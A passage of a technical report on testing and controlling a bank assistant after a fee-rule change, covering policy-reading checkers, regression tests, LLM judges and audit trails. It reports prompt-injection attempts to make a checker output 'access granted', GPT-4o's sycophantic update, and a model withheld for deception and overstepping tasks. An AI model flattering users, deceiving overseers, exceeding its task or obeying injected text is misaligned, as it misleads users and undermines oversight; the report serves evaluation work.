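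The bank should also have the assistant get the program's result before telling a customer whether a dispute is in time. If the program runs only when the assistant files a dispute, it will stop the assistant from filing one about the February fee. But it won't catch the mistake if the assistant wrongly tells the customer with the March fee that it is too late, because the assistant then files nothing.

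### Whether models follow a changed policy

A model that receives a new policy may still apply the one it learned in training. Testers can check for this by changing the policy while keeping the content the same, as in a flip case.

OpenAI's main test of gpt-oss-safeguard measures whether the model can apply several policies at once. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3 percent and the smaller one 43.6 percent. A model got credit for a text only if its verdict was right under every policy supplied, so these scores understate its accuracy on each policy. If errors were independent, 46.3 percent would correspond to about 86 percent accuracy per policy with five policies per text, or about 93 percent with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the real accuracy per policy is unknown.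 Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent on the same test, and the larger model scored 32.5 percent before OpenAI trained it to apply policies.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, directly tested the effect of a changed policy by showing checkers 265 images under different policies, such as one for medical education that allows nudity and one for families that forbids it. Nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and not under others. Their paired score counts a pair of opposite cases only if the checker gets both right. A checker that ignored the policy would get about half the individual decisions right and none of the pairs. The table gives percentages.

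| Checker | Individual decisions correct | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4, a specialized safety model, almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. The general-purpose models did better, but the best got only about half the pairs right.

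Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of this kind, penalizing the model unless it rated an image as clearly more objectionable under the policy that forbade it than under the one that allowed it. Without this penalty, the average F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, fell from 76.9 to 59.2. The model got 86 percent of individual decisions right on familiar policies, but only 70 percent on policies unlike those in its training.

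Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) warns that a checker may not adapt to a new policy just because the policy is in its prompt. SingGuard's developers edited rules, for instance by adding an exemption, and then updated the correct verdicts for the same content. A model trained on these examples did better in tests with changing rules, but it was still right only 74 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a model without this training.

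For text, *BabelSafe* shows that a checker performs better when it is given the relevant rule. After the first of two training rounds, its checker had seen no examples for a tenth of the rules. On cases under those rules, its average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 without the relevant rule and 0.75 with it. The second round covered these rules and raised the average to 0.85, level with the rules covered in the first round. A checker can apply a rule it was not trained on, but it does so better after training on examples.

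None of the new rules in *BabelSafe* reversed an old one, so the test doesn't show whether a checker trained on a 60-day limit would follow a policy text with a 90-day one. One reason to doubt it is that the fully trained checker's average F1 fell only from 0.84 to 0.79 when the developers removed the rules from its input. It could evidently decide most cases from what it learned in training, which becomes a problem once a learned rule is out of date.

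### Rules with exceptions

A policy-reading checker also has to work out how rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest policy has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions that can suspend a rule and conditions that can make it stricter. The hardest expresses similar rules in invented terms that the policy defines, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. The checker has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven. The table shows the percentage of lists that were exactly right.

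| Checker and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

As in OpenAI's test, one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong, so these figures are lower than the accuracy on each rule. The answer key came from a vote among language models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90 percent of the answers they checked, so even a perfect checker might not score 100. Newer models would probably do better.

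Given the whole policy at once, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the list right if the policy had exceptions. It succeeded in 42 percent of cases when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related parts of the policy. A bank should therefore give a checker a fee rule with its start date and exceptions, and leave out the rest of the fee policy, but checking 30 rules this way takes 30 requests.

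Many errors came from models reacting to a single phrase. They sometimes counted a statement against the chatbot when it had only quoted or denied the statement. They also applied an exception because a few words seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. A bank's checker could make a similar mistake if a customer wrote about "the fee on my March statement" but the bank had charged the fee in February.

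### Classifiers trained on one policy

Traditional safety classifiers learn a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. But these classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI says that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

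That advantage depends on training for the right policy. *BabelSafe* takes its rules from AI regulations and similar official documents. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a classifier trained on general safety categories, detected 4 percent of violations in the harder *BabelSafe* requests. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, detected 72 percent.

OpenAI combines the two approaches in some areas, using fast classifiers to find content on a sensitive subject and Safety Reasoner to examine it. A bank could similarly train a classifier to recognize messages about fee disputes and have a program apply the limit. The classifier wouldn't need retraining when the limit changes, because the disputes would still look the same.

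The bank needs to measure false alarms whichever checker it uses. *BabelSafe* reports that its checker detected 97 percent of violations among its harder requests but flagged 19 percent of the acceptable ones. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. At those rates, the checker would block 97 wrong answers and 1,881 correct ones. The developers deliberately made these requests hard to tell apart, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary answers would probably be lower. But if the assistant is usually right, even a modest false-alarm rate means most blocked answers are correct.

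### Letting a language model edit the program

A program applies its rules consistently, but someone has to update them. In *VEPA*, a language model proposes the updates and conventional software checks them. Each rule consists of conditions and a decision to allow or refuse. The conditions can test only categories, so other software has to count the days first and sort each dispute into an age group. Suppose the bank has rule A and the language model proposes adding rule B:

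| Rule | Fee charged | Age of fee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on any date | 61–90 days | refuse |
| B | from 1 March 2027 | 61–90 days | allow |

The fee from 2 March meets the conditions of both rules, which give opposite decisions. The software detects the overlap, rejects the edit and reports the conflicting pair to the language model. The model can then try again, for example by limiting rule A to fees charged before March.

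The conflict check misses other mistakes. If the language model changes rule A from "refuse" to "allow", no two rules conflict, but the bank will accept the dispute about the February fee. To catch this, the software also needs to run the new version on old cases. *VEPA* gives each candidate one score for correcting earlier mistakes and another for preserving correct decisions, and chooses the candidate whose lower score is highest. A candidate with scores of 0.80 and 0.85 would beat one with 0.90 and 0.70. This is a reasonable compromise when the right rule is uncertain, but it allows some regressions. A bank could instead reject any version that fails a required regression test.

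*VEPA* also keeps a new rule inactive until enough cases support it. It starts by treating every possible error rate for the rule as equally likely. After *n* supporting cases and no contradictions, the median estimate of the error rate is:

1 − 0.5^(1/(n + 1))

This falls below *VEPA*'s 5 percent maximum at 13 cases. One contradiction raises the number of supporting cases needed to about 32. The requirement guards against rules that fit a few cases by chance, but it doesn't suit a legal change with an effective date. The new fee limit binds the bank two months before any real dispute can depend on it, so the bank would have to supply invented cases as evidence.

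Old cases can count against a correct new rule. If the bank's records didn't separate fees charged before and after 1 March, every correct refusal of a 70-day-old fee under the old limit would appear to contradict rule B. *VEPA* learns from feedback on past decisions and doesn't read new legal texts, so someone still has to notice that the law has changed.

In a test on recorded agent actions from three safety benchmarks, *VEPA* reached an F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative, which kept its policy as notes in ordinary language. Without the software checks on edits, *VEPA*'s score fell by 0.13. Consistently applied rules can still be wrong, and on the cases that the active rules covered, F1 was 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another. One source of error is the language model that first turns each action into a structured record, because it can misread the action.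 If it can't find a fact, it enters "unknown". A rule that allows any dispute "not over 90 days" old would then accept a fee of unknown age, unless the rule explicitly excluded that value.

### An edit checker and 906 faulty edits

In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) measured how often an automated checker misses bad edits. Their system stores 250 financial formulas as code, along with each formula's required inputs and the points a user might leave unclear, such as whether an interest rate is a percentage or a decimal. If clarifying such a point changes the calculation, the system edits the code. Before accepting the edit, it runs the code on five sample inputs and checks whether the results change as the formula's specification says they should.

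The researchers generated 906 edits containing deliberate errors and excluded 27 in which the error made no difference to the arithmetic. The checker rejected 859 of the remaining 879 and wrongly accepted 20, or 2.3 percent. Most of the 20 involved code with a condition, where none of the five inputs reached the faulty part. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show how many errors the checker would catch in edits written by a language model.

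The fee rule is also code with a condition, so if all five sample fees date from February, the checker never runs the part that applies to fees from March. Five random cases could easily miss that part too, so testers should choose cases for each part of the rule, as for any automated control. Even then, the check compares the code only with its specification. If the specification wrongly gives every fee 90 days, code with the same error will pass.

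Ko and colleagues also wrote 80 test questions that should not get a plain numerical answer, for example because an input was missing or out of range. When a single prompt described all the checks, the model still gave a number 27.5 percent of the time. Their system, VerifiQuant, which goes through the checks in separate steps and runs some of them as code, did so 10.4 percent of the time. A version that used the same steps but had the model read every check as text did about as well, at 8.8 percent. In this test, separating the steps mattered more than running the checks as code.

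The code also helped VerifiQuant answer more of the valid questions. It answered 84 percent, compared with 75 percent for the text version, in which the model wrote its own programs and some failed to run. The single prompt answered 93 percent, so VerifiQuant's extra safety meant leaving more valid questions unanswered. It left a much larger share unanswered when the questions were written without reference to the stored formulas. Financial experts judged 34 of these answerable, and VerifiQuant answered seven, mostly because it had no suitable formula for the others. A bank that blocks whatever its rules don't cover needs enough staff to handle those cases.

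### What a checker cannot repair

To prevent Air Canada's loss, a checker would have had to compare the chatbot's answer with the fare policy before Jake Moffatt saw it. A program that controls refunds would not have helped, because it would have refused his claim as the airline did.

An assistant can also make the right decision and explain it wrongly. For example, it might correctly refuse the dispute about the February fee but add that customers always have 60 days. The program would allow this response because the refusal is correct, but a customer who also has a fee from March may then give up on disputing it. A checker that reads the policy might catch the false sentence, or the bank could have software insert an approved explanation for each outcome. The bank shouldn't use the checker's reasoning as the explanation, because OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include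 invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

Checking takes time, so OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user receives the answer. If a bank did this, it could send a correction later, but by then the customer might have acted on the wrong answer.

A checker also depends on the facts it receives. VerifiQuant checks that a value is within the permitted range but not that it came from the right place in the text. If the assistant picks the April fee when the customer means the February fee, the fee program will approve a dispute over the wrong fee. A checker can't correct a policy that misstates what the company wants, such as the airline's $50 rule for delayed flights in PolicyBank.

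A customer's message may contain instructions meant for the checker. In one of OpenAI's tests, users tried to make gpt-oss-safeguard output "access granted" against its instructions. The attempts failed 73 percent of the time with the larger model and 51 percent with the smaller one. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, but a policy-reading checker also has to process text from strangers. The fee program receives only two dates, so a customer would have to mislead the model that supplies them.

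### Version number, effective date and rollback

Financial practices apply most directly when the checker is an ordinary program. The bank can put the fee program through the same steps as other rule code, such as DRR in derivatives reporting. These steps run from agreeing on a legal reading to comparing the old and new versions before the cutover. The bank can also install the program before the new limit takes effect, because the program selects the limit by charge date.

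Auditors who use benchmarking rely on an earlier test of a program that hasn't changed. This would work for the date comparison but not for the model that identifies the fee. Ko and colleagues ran VerifiQuant twice with identical settings, and the two runs disagreed about what was wrong with 10 of the 80 unanswerable questions. For a checker that reads the policy, the bank needs to record both the model version and the policy text, and test again when either changes. The bank can select the rule in effect on the charge date and send only that rule to the checker.

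Rolling back a checker leaves the assistant unchanged, which is convenient if the checker is faulty, but the two may then apply different limits. The bank can avoid this by having both read the limit from the same table. A typing error in the table would then give both the wrong limit, so the bank has to check the table separately against the approved rule.

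## Testing an assistant after a rule change

An auditor can test a fully automated control once and rely on the result in later years, as long as the same input always gives the same output and nobody has changed the program or its settings. The hypothetical bank's fee program meets these conditions, but an assistant built on a language model does not, so the bank has to ask the assistant many more questions after a rule change and repeat them later.

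### Why one test is not enough

Unlike the fee program, which receives two dates, the assistant receives whatever the customer writes. A model may give different answers to "Can I still dispute the fee from 2 March?" and "you took money off me in early march, too late to complain?", even though they describe the same case. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a small model did much worse on programming tasks when the message stated them less directly.

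An assistant can also give different answers to the same prompt. Models usually choose each token partly at random. An operator can switch off this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but answers may still vary. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, cites research that attributes the remaining variation mainly to how many requests a supplier's computers process together. It also cites an experiment in which accuracy differed by up to 15 percent between runs at temperature zero.

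*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a token's probability shifts slightly from run to run. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An assistant that gives "90" a probability of 0.99 should therefore be fairly stable, while one that gives "60" and "90" similar probabilities may switch between them.

Many differences between replies are harmless. When Shah and colleagues repeated part of a pilot for their study of LLM judges, 30 of 72 replies changed, but only one correct detection changed. Testers should therefore compare the assistant's decisions rather than its wording.

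The bank also can't be sure the program has stayed the same, because the supplier controls the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model launched in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it did not proactively announce an update in April 2025 because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A bank can request a fixed version of a model, but only until the supplier retires it.

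*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests that runs automatically after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way retrieval ranks passages, and after major updates to the documents. The bank would also need to run the tests after a change to the fee limit, but it has to revise them first.

### A test set for the new fee limit

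The bank needs four groups of test cases, and each catches a different error.

| Group | Example | Answer under the old rule | Answer now | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip cases | Fee from 2 March, disputed on 10 May | refuse | accept | The old limit is still in place |
| Cases that must not change | Fee from 15 April, disputed on 10 May | accept | accept | The update damaged ordinary disputes |
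| | Fee from 2 March, disputed on 10 June | refuse | refuse | The assistant accepts every dispute |
| Cases dated before the change | Fee from 20 February, disputed on 10 May | refuse | refuse | Every fee gets 90 days |
| Nearby rules | Error on a card statement sent on 2 March, reported on 10 May | refuse | refuse | The new limit has spread to other deadlines |

The last row assumes that the bank's credit cards keep a separate 60-day limit, which runs from the statement. Replacing every "60 days" in the prompt would wrongly change that limit too, and a model trained on many examples with 90 days might also apply 90 days to credit cards.

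Testers should take the expected answers from the legal department's approved reading of the rule. For each group, they then vary the way customers ask. Some customers give the wrong charge date, or none, and the assistant should look it up. Others raise the dispute thirty messages into a conversation about something else. Testers need to check both what the assistant tells the customer and what it files, since the two can differ.

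Testers can check the test set by running it on systems they know are faulty. The version from before the update should fail the flip cases, and a version that gives every fee 90 days should fail the cases from February. If the old version passes a flip case every time, that case probably doesn't test the change.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) ran a similar test on a system that processes tickets. The researchers removed key safety constraints and ran 60 samples from each of two datasets. The policy score fell by 0.97 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other, and the automatic release check rejected the version. The check also rejected a version with biased ticket routing, although its policy score fell by only 0.08 and 0.02. An outdated fee limit would be harder to detect in an overall score because it affects few disputes.

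### How many questions to ask

If an assistant answers a random sample of 59 questions without a failure, the bank can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 5 percent. Showing a rate below 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 questions. The bank has to apply this to each group separately. It might use 299 flip cases, since these involve the customers the new rule is meant to help, and 59 cases in each of the other three groups, for a total of 476 questions.

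A tester might be tempted to save work by asking about the fee from 2 March 300 times. That would show how consistently the assistant answers one question, but very little about the others. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, where *N* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Every run counts in full if *ρ* is 0, and all the runs together count as one if it is 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same items ten times each, so ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. More runs hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/*ρ*. The table applies these correlations to three ways of collecting 300 answers. An assistant that talks to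 customers may have a different correlation.

| Design | Worth, if ρ = 0.50 | Worth, if ρ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question, 300 runs | 2 | 1 |
| 60 questions, 5 runs each | 100 | 64 |
| 300 questions, 1 run each | 300 | 300 |

Similar questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats related questions as a cluster, and if the scores in a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation. Suppose testers create 300 questions by putting different dates into three templates. If the model misreads one template, 100 questions may fail together, and if it reads all three correctly, the testers have learned little about how it handles other wordings. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual statistical corrections understate the uncertainty when there are only a few clusters. The bank would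 learn more by using several hundred real messages from past disputes, each from a different customer, and changing the dates.

The usual error bars can also mislead. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the standard method to calculate them on tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. That method estimates the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of cases. If all 59 answers are correct, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the assistant never fails. The sampling formula supports only the weaker claim that the assistant's failure rate is below 5 percent.

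Repeated runs are still useful for finding unstable answers. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run has a 10 percent chance of revealing the mistake, and ten runs have a 65 percent chance. The bank could repeat the questions where a mistake is most likely, such as those about disputes on days 90 and 91.

A language model that errs on 1 percent of questions will almost certainly fail at least one of 476 regression tests, even if the update did no harm, whereas one failure in ordinary software usually means that the update broke something. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing regression tests, builds on an earlier argument that testers should look for drops within groups of related cases, because single cases are too erratic and an overall average hides too much. The bank should therefore compare each group's scores before and after the update, except for the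 flip cases, whose correct answer has changed. If even a 1 percent failure rate is too high, the bank can let the fee program make the decision and test the assistant only on identifying the fee and explaining the result.

### When the tests go out of date

A test set contains its own copy of the rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that keeps a core set of experts' test cases from one rule version to the next, so that rewriting the rules can't break a correct answer unnoticed. This is a good safeguard as long as the correct answer stays the same. If nobody updates the old tests for the new fee limit, a correct assistant will fail them, and a developer may mistakenly restore the old 60 days.

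*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a case from SOP-Bench, a test of how well AI agents follow industrial procedures. An agent has to decide what to do about an account suspected of abusing a referral program. The account has four points for "No Violation" and three for "Misleading Ad Copy", which calls for closing the account. Under the earlier rule, the category with the most points determined the outcome, so the correct answer was to do nothing. The maintainers then amended the rule to give priority to any eligible category that requires closure. The agent should now close the account, even though the facts are the same.

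In this case the maintainers changed the rule to fit the answers. The stored answer was already closure, so SOP-Bench had marked agents wrong for correctly following the earlier rule. Nine of the 200 stored answers contradicted that rule and two more depended on how to break a tie, while all 200 agree with the amended rule. The maintainers call the amendment a clarification, but it could raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved. Anyone comparing two scores needs to know which version of the rule was used for each.

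At the bank, each test case should include the charge date, the dispute date and the rule version behind the expected answer. Suppose an old case includes only the fee's age, 70 days, and the expected answer is a refusal. If someone adds the same question for the new rule, with acceptance as the expected answer, no assistant can reliably pass both cases. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of such contradictions among the 59,997 cases in PolicyGuardBench, though they couldn't establish which answers were right or whether a rule change had caused the contradictions. Searching for identical questions with different expected answers takes little effort and would find the bank's mistake.

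The program that grades the answers can contain an incorrect rule too. In WorkArena++, a test with office tasks, one task allows at most an hour between scheduled requests, but the grading program accepted gaps of up to 24 hours. A grading program can also check too little. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai got full marks for replies that gave the right totals but the wrong conclusions about the budget. A test that only searches the assistant's answer for "90 days" would pass the reply "The 90 days do not apply to your March fee."

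Some expected answers are wrong from the start. In RuleArena Tax, a set of 300 tax returns, the program that calculated the answers did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative number. Xiao and Cai corrected this, which changed 27 answers, including one that went from a refund of $387 to a bill of $703. When they regraded the models' saved responses, the number marked correct rose from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna, from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5 and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B.

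The responses could be reused because the tax instructions and questions had not changed. After a real rule change, the assistant receives different instructions or documents, so the bank has to collect new responses.

### A judge with an incomplete record

Ordinary code can compare an assistant's "accept" or "refuse" with the expected answer, but it can't easily assess an explanation, so companies often use an LLM judge for that. They may give the judge a record of amendments to help it apply the current rule. In November 2026, Shah and colleagues published a test of what happens when this record has gaps.

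They used documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet and keeps an index of which document replaced which. They chose 48 replacements and wrote an answer for each that wrongly cited the old document. They also wrote three kinds of correct answer to expose judges that take shortcuts:

- an answer that cites the new document
- an answer that cites the old document, but for a date before its replacement
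- an answer that cites an old document that a newer one updated without replacing, so the old one is still in force

The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with sentences about the replacement removed. In most of the tests they also received a line from the record stating whether the cited document was in force. A judge got credit for catching a wrong citation only if its reason was that the cited document had been replaced.

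When the record was correct, three of the judges caught all 48 wrong citations and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half the links, so that the record wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 wrong citations each judge caught, and how many of 48 correct answers citing an updated document it wrongly flagged.

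| Judge | Caught, texts only | Caught, faulty record | Caught, faulty record with warning | False alarms, texts only | False alarms, faulty record | False alarms, faulty record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

All the judges did worse with the faulty record than with no record, even though they had both texts. They usually missed the error without objecting to the answer. The same happened when the researchers removed a different random half of the links. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to none. Half of the 24 affected citations were the same in both rounds.

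The researchers also changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, but this helped little. Gemini caught 6, GPT-5.5 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. A warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements worked much better for every judge except Gemma. Presenting the line as an unverified note had a similar effect, though Gemini caught only 18 and Gemma 2. The improvements were statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but not for Claude, which had lost only eight catches to begin with.

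However, the warning also brought back most of the false alarms, even though the record was correct about every updated document. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. When the researchers let the judges report a conflict between the two, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 wrong citations, while the other judges rarely or never did.

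Relying on the texts also led to errors. Without a record, the judges raised false alarms about updated documents only when the old and new titles were nearly identical, and some judges missed many replacements that had a new title. Claude caught 7 of these 15 replacements, and Gemma caught 2. A judge might therefore overlook a new fee schedule if the bank had also renamed it.

A pilot with another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, showed why a test set needs cases dated before the change. Qwen flagged 42 of the 48 wrong citations, but it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that were correct for their date. Adding two worked examples to its prompt reduced these false alarms to five.

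The main result rests on 36 different replacements in one collection of technical documents, and the researchers can't say why the judges followed the record. The differences between judges may not hold elsewhere. But a bank can easily guard against the problem in its own tests by giving the judge the approved answer to each question, so the judge doesn't have to work out which rule applies. Live conversations have no approved answers. If a judge reviews them, the bank can remove a few entries from a copy of its amendment record and check whether the judge still flags the outdated answers.

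### Two release decisions at OpenAI

A company can also change an assistant's behavior without changing any rule. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, not only flattering them but also validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

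Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and hands-on trials by experts, then gave the update to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the experts' impressions against good scores. It decided to release the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

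The company thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial with a small group of users measured much the same thing, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too agreeable. If the bank judged its assistant by customer satisfaction, it would be likely to miss wrong answers for a similar reason, since a customer with a February fee will be happier to be told 90 days than the correct answer.

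OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when other measurements looked good. A list matching each rule in the Model Spec to at least one release test would have exposed the missing sycophancy test earlier.

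On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The model was due in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to offer it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

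The decision fits the policy that OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o rollback. In 2025 the company had no release test for sycophancy, whereas by 2026 it was looking for deception and overstepping a task. The decision also matters to customers who plan around a supplier's schedule. A bank that had counted on the October model to handle a new rule would have had to use an older model when the rule took effect.

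### Staged release and monitoring

A company can limit the damage from errors its tests miss by releasing a new version in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages for its models. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment. When its own staff start using the model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. Once the model is available outside the company, OpenAI adds safeguards against misuse and misaligned behavior. A government may also ask for a gradual release. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 one approved customer at a time because of security concerns.

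The bank could have the new assistant answer test questions first, then questions from staff, then questions from 5 percent of customers. It should finish these stages before 1 March, because the new rule covers all customers from its effective date and the bank can't give the 90-day limit to only 5 percent of them in March. The assistant it tests should apply each limit according to the charge date. The bank should also avoid switching to a new model at the same time, because if answers got worse, staff would have trouble telling which change was responsible.

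A small stage is good at revealing faults that affect many conversations, but it can easily miss errors in applying the new rule. Suppose the bank receives 5,000 fee disputes a month and the new limit changes the answer in 2 percent of them, or 100 disputes. A 5 percent stage would include about five of these. If the assistant got a tenth of such disputes wrong, the chance of even one error among the five would be only 41 percent, and someone would still have to notice it. A stage that ended before 1 May would include none of the affected disputes.

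After the release, the bank can monitor the cases that the rule change affects. From 1 May, the assistant should accept nearly every dispute about a fee that was charged 61 to 90 days ago, if the charge was made on or after 1 March. A program can count the refusals in this group every day and alert staff if there are more than a few. The bank also needs to check a sample of accepted disputes about fees charged before 1 March, since customers won't complain if the assistant mistakenly allows them an extra 30 days.

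The bank can also ask the live assistant a fixed set of questions every day, using test accounts so no real money moves. If the results for one group suddenly get worse and the bank has changed nothing, the supplier may have changed the model. Staff can then run the full test set and ask the supplier about it before more customers get wrong answers. The bank should decide in advance how many failures will stop the assistant from handling disputes, and who has the authority to stop it at night or on a weekend.

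## Records that show which rule produced an answer

When monitoring turns up a wrong refusal, the hypothetical bank has to find out which rule caused it. A customer may also complain two years later, after the bank has rewritten the prompt several times and the supplier has retired the model. The bank therefore needs an audit trail, a set of records that lets an outsider establish what the bank decided, when, under which version of the rule, and who approved that version. Because the outsider has no reason to trust the bank, any later changes to the records must also be detectable.

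### What American brokers have to keep

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 specifies in detail which records brokers must keep and how, which makes it a useful model for the bank even though it doesn't bind the bank. The rule, published in eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker to keep business communications for at least three years and core records such as ledgers for at least six.

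Brokers that stored these records electronically once had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains an alternative, available since 2023, that lets people change a record as long as the system keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must contain:

- every change to the record and every deletion
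- the date and time of each change, and of the record's creation
- the identity of the person responsible, where there is one
- anything else needed to recreate the original

The bank's bitemporal table comes close to this because it keeps replaced rows and the time of each change, but the bank would have to add a column for names.

These requirements protect existing records, but they don't make a broker record which rule it applied to a particular customer. An examiner can often work that out by looking up the compliance manual in use on the date of a message, because another provision requires the broker to keep each version of the manual until three years after it stops using that version. If the broker keeps a message for three years, the manual from that date will be available for at least as long.

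Dates are less helpful for showing which rule produced an AI assistant's answer. Two customers who write on the same afternoon may get answers based on different passages, or on different prompts if one of them opened the chat before an update. The bank therefore has to record the rule version with each answer.

### From the legal text to a line of code

In DRR, the shared code for derivatives reporting, developers can record the reason for a piece of logic next to the logic. ISDA's *Modelling Guide* gives an example from the American rules, a field for the identifier of whoever submits the report. The regulation defines the field that way, but a programmer also needs to know how to find the submitter when a trade involves several firms. The working group's note in the code explains that the program should first check whether the trade took place on a swap execution facility, a type of regulated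 trading platform, because the facility then has to submit the report. If it didn't, the program checks the other parties.

The note lists the DRR Peer Review Group as its author and gives the date as "09/03/22", which could be 9 March or 3 September. An auditor checking whether the group decided before or after another event would need another source.

Such notes are short, and the discussion behind them is in the working group's minutes. In October 2025 ISDA invited suppliers to propose an AI tool that would search those minutes and connect each coding decision to the regulation. ISDA chose Gentek AI in March 2026, and *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported the launch that October. ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023, since updated) calls the tool the DRR Tracer Agent. A user can look up any field in a DRR report and see why firms report it that way.

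The tool uses AI to extract the reasons, so it could attribute a decision to the wrong discussion. A firm that wants to defend a report to its regulator should read the original minutes. The tool also covers only the shared code, so it can't explain why a firm's own eligibility logic left out a trade or identify which version of DRR the firm was running that day. The firm needs its own records of both.

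The Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing the DRR code for Canada's current reporting manual and plans to work with ISDA on coding the next revision. In South Africa, the only licensed trade repository, Strate, will publish the reporting rules as DRR code before derivatives reporting begins. An auditor there could compare a firm's logic with the published code instead of with an industry group's interpretation of the rules.

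### What an assistant's record needs

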